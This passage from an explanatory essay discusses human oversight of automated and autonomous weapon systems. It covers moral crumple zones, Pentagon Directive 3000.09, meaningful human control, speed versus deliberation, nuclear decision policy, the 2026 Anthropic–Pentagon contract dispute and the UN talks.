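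The Tempe crash fits the pattern. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not Uber, which had designed the braking delay and supervised her badly. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet his department had chosen to use the system, which he had himself estimated was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

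Operators can still be at fault. The Tempe operator was looking away from the road, and the Detroit officers could have checked the match. Elish argues that people should be held responsible in proportion to their control. In these cases, most of the control belonged to the people who chose the system, the staffing and the time allowed for each check. The concept also weakens the accountability argument for human oversight, because naming a responsible person makes an institution more accountable only if that person could realistically have prevented the harm, or if the people who designed the job must also answer for it.

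### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The AI Act doesn't cover systems built exclusively for military use, and California's law exempts some defence work. Armed forces therefore write many of their own rules on how far soldiers should trust machines in war.

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A commander can exercise the judgment beforehand, by deciding where to use the weapon, for how long and against what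 kind of target.

The directive also requires developers to test the weapon realistically. Senior officials must normally approve it before development and again before the military fields it. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including systems that defend a crewed ship or base, under an operator's supervision, against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

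American officials have defended the word "appropriate" as flexible, since the right amount of human involvement differs between a torpedo and a system that shoots down rockets. More manual control can also reduce accuracy, as when a guided missile hits its intended target more reliably than a pilot aiming by eye. But "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human involvement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, adds that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the definitions.

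The Pentagon claims to do more than the directive requires. An official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But Bloomberg's report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also describes an unpublished April revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop, and adds that the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems. The passage doesn't authorise such systems now, and the revision also warns that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas.

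Even if a person approves every target, AI can make that approval a weaker safeguard by leaving less time to check each one. According to the doctrine, AI is expected to increase the pace of operations. If ten officers divide 50 proposed targets among themselves in an eight-hour day, they have 96 minutes for each. With 500 targets, they would have less than ten. The software company whose reviewers ran out of time had the same problem, but its mistakes were easier to undo.

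### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but its meaning is also unclear. Green cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) on its "inherent imprecision".

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to make the idea of meaningful human control precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A weapon that can't distinguish a surrendering soldier from an attacking one fails this condition, because its users have a reason to spare the soldier who is surrendering. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person in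 the chain of design and use understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

On this account, a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. An officer who approves strikes every few seconds without knowing how the software chose them doesn't meet the tracing condition. A naval commander who sends an autonomous vehicle to destroy mines in an empty stretch of sea might meet both conditions without approving a single detonation. The tracing condition also offers some protection against moral crumple zones, because an operator who never had the chance to understand the system can't meet it.

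The conditions are more useful for judging a weapon's design than for enforcing a treaty. An inspector can check whether a weapon has an "approve" button, but can't easily check whether the weapon responds to moral reasons, and governments rarely let rivals examine their software.

### The argument about speed

The strongest case for letting a weapon act alone is defence against fast attacks. Suppose 40 drones will reach a ship within a minute, and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot. She can approve only 12 shots, so 28 drones get through even if every shot hits. She could approve the whole engagement at once, or let the system fire while she watches, but then she isn't judging individual targets.

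Human supervision can fail badly when people must decide quickly. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and little information beyond what the machine supplied. They fired, killing both airmen.

The case against speed is that a mistake can spread before anyone notices it. If two rival navies both use automatic systems, a false alarm could make one side fire, and the other side's system would correctly detect a real attack and fire back. A delay might result in the loss of a ship, but it might also prevent a war.

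In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. A useful human partner needs knowledge that the machine lacks and enough time to apply it, and Petrov had both. His success doesn't show that another officer would have done the same.

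The two arguments apply to different weapons. A gun that shoots down objects close to a ship has to be fast, and its errors, though sometimes deadly, usually affect only what is nearby. A strike on another country's territory can usually wait, and it could do much more harm. The off-switch calculation leads to the same conclusion, because waiting for a fallible judge is worth more when a wrong action would be catastrophic.

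In Lima in November 2024, U.S. President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty, doesn't define human control and provides for no inspections. It also covers only the decision itself. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI's warning of an attack would still make that decision, but might have no independent way to check whether the attack was real.

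American guidance from October 2024 went further by forbidding the use of AI to remove a person from actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as those critical to carrying it out. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum behind that guidance in June 2026. This shows how easily one administration can withdraw another's rules, though it doesn't show that launch policy has changed.

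### The 2026 dispute and the UN talks

AI companies can also set limits through their contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said that current AI was not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it may do, and that a private supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations.

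In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings that spring were split between the two sides.

Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, which is a reason to leave military policy to the government. But a manufacturer, such as an aircraft maker, has good reason not to sell its product for a use in which it believes the product will fail. It is also unclear how much a contract can achieve. The wording OpenAI published from its own agreement with the Pentagon bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That clause by itself may exclude very little, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't generally require a person in the loop.

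The directive may also change. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg story. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, described as the military's 12th combatant command in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Officials were setting deadlines for it by December, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

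International talks have moved slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. Secretary-General António Guterres had already called for a binding agreement by 2026. The Geneva group's working draft would prohibit some weapons and regulate others. It refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". Governments gave the group until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to finish. The group decides by consensus, so any country developing these weapons can block a text that would restrict them.
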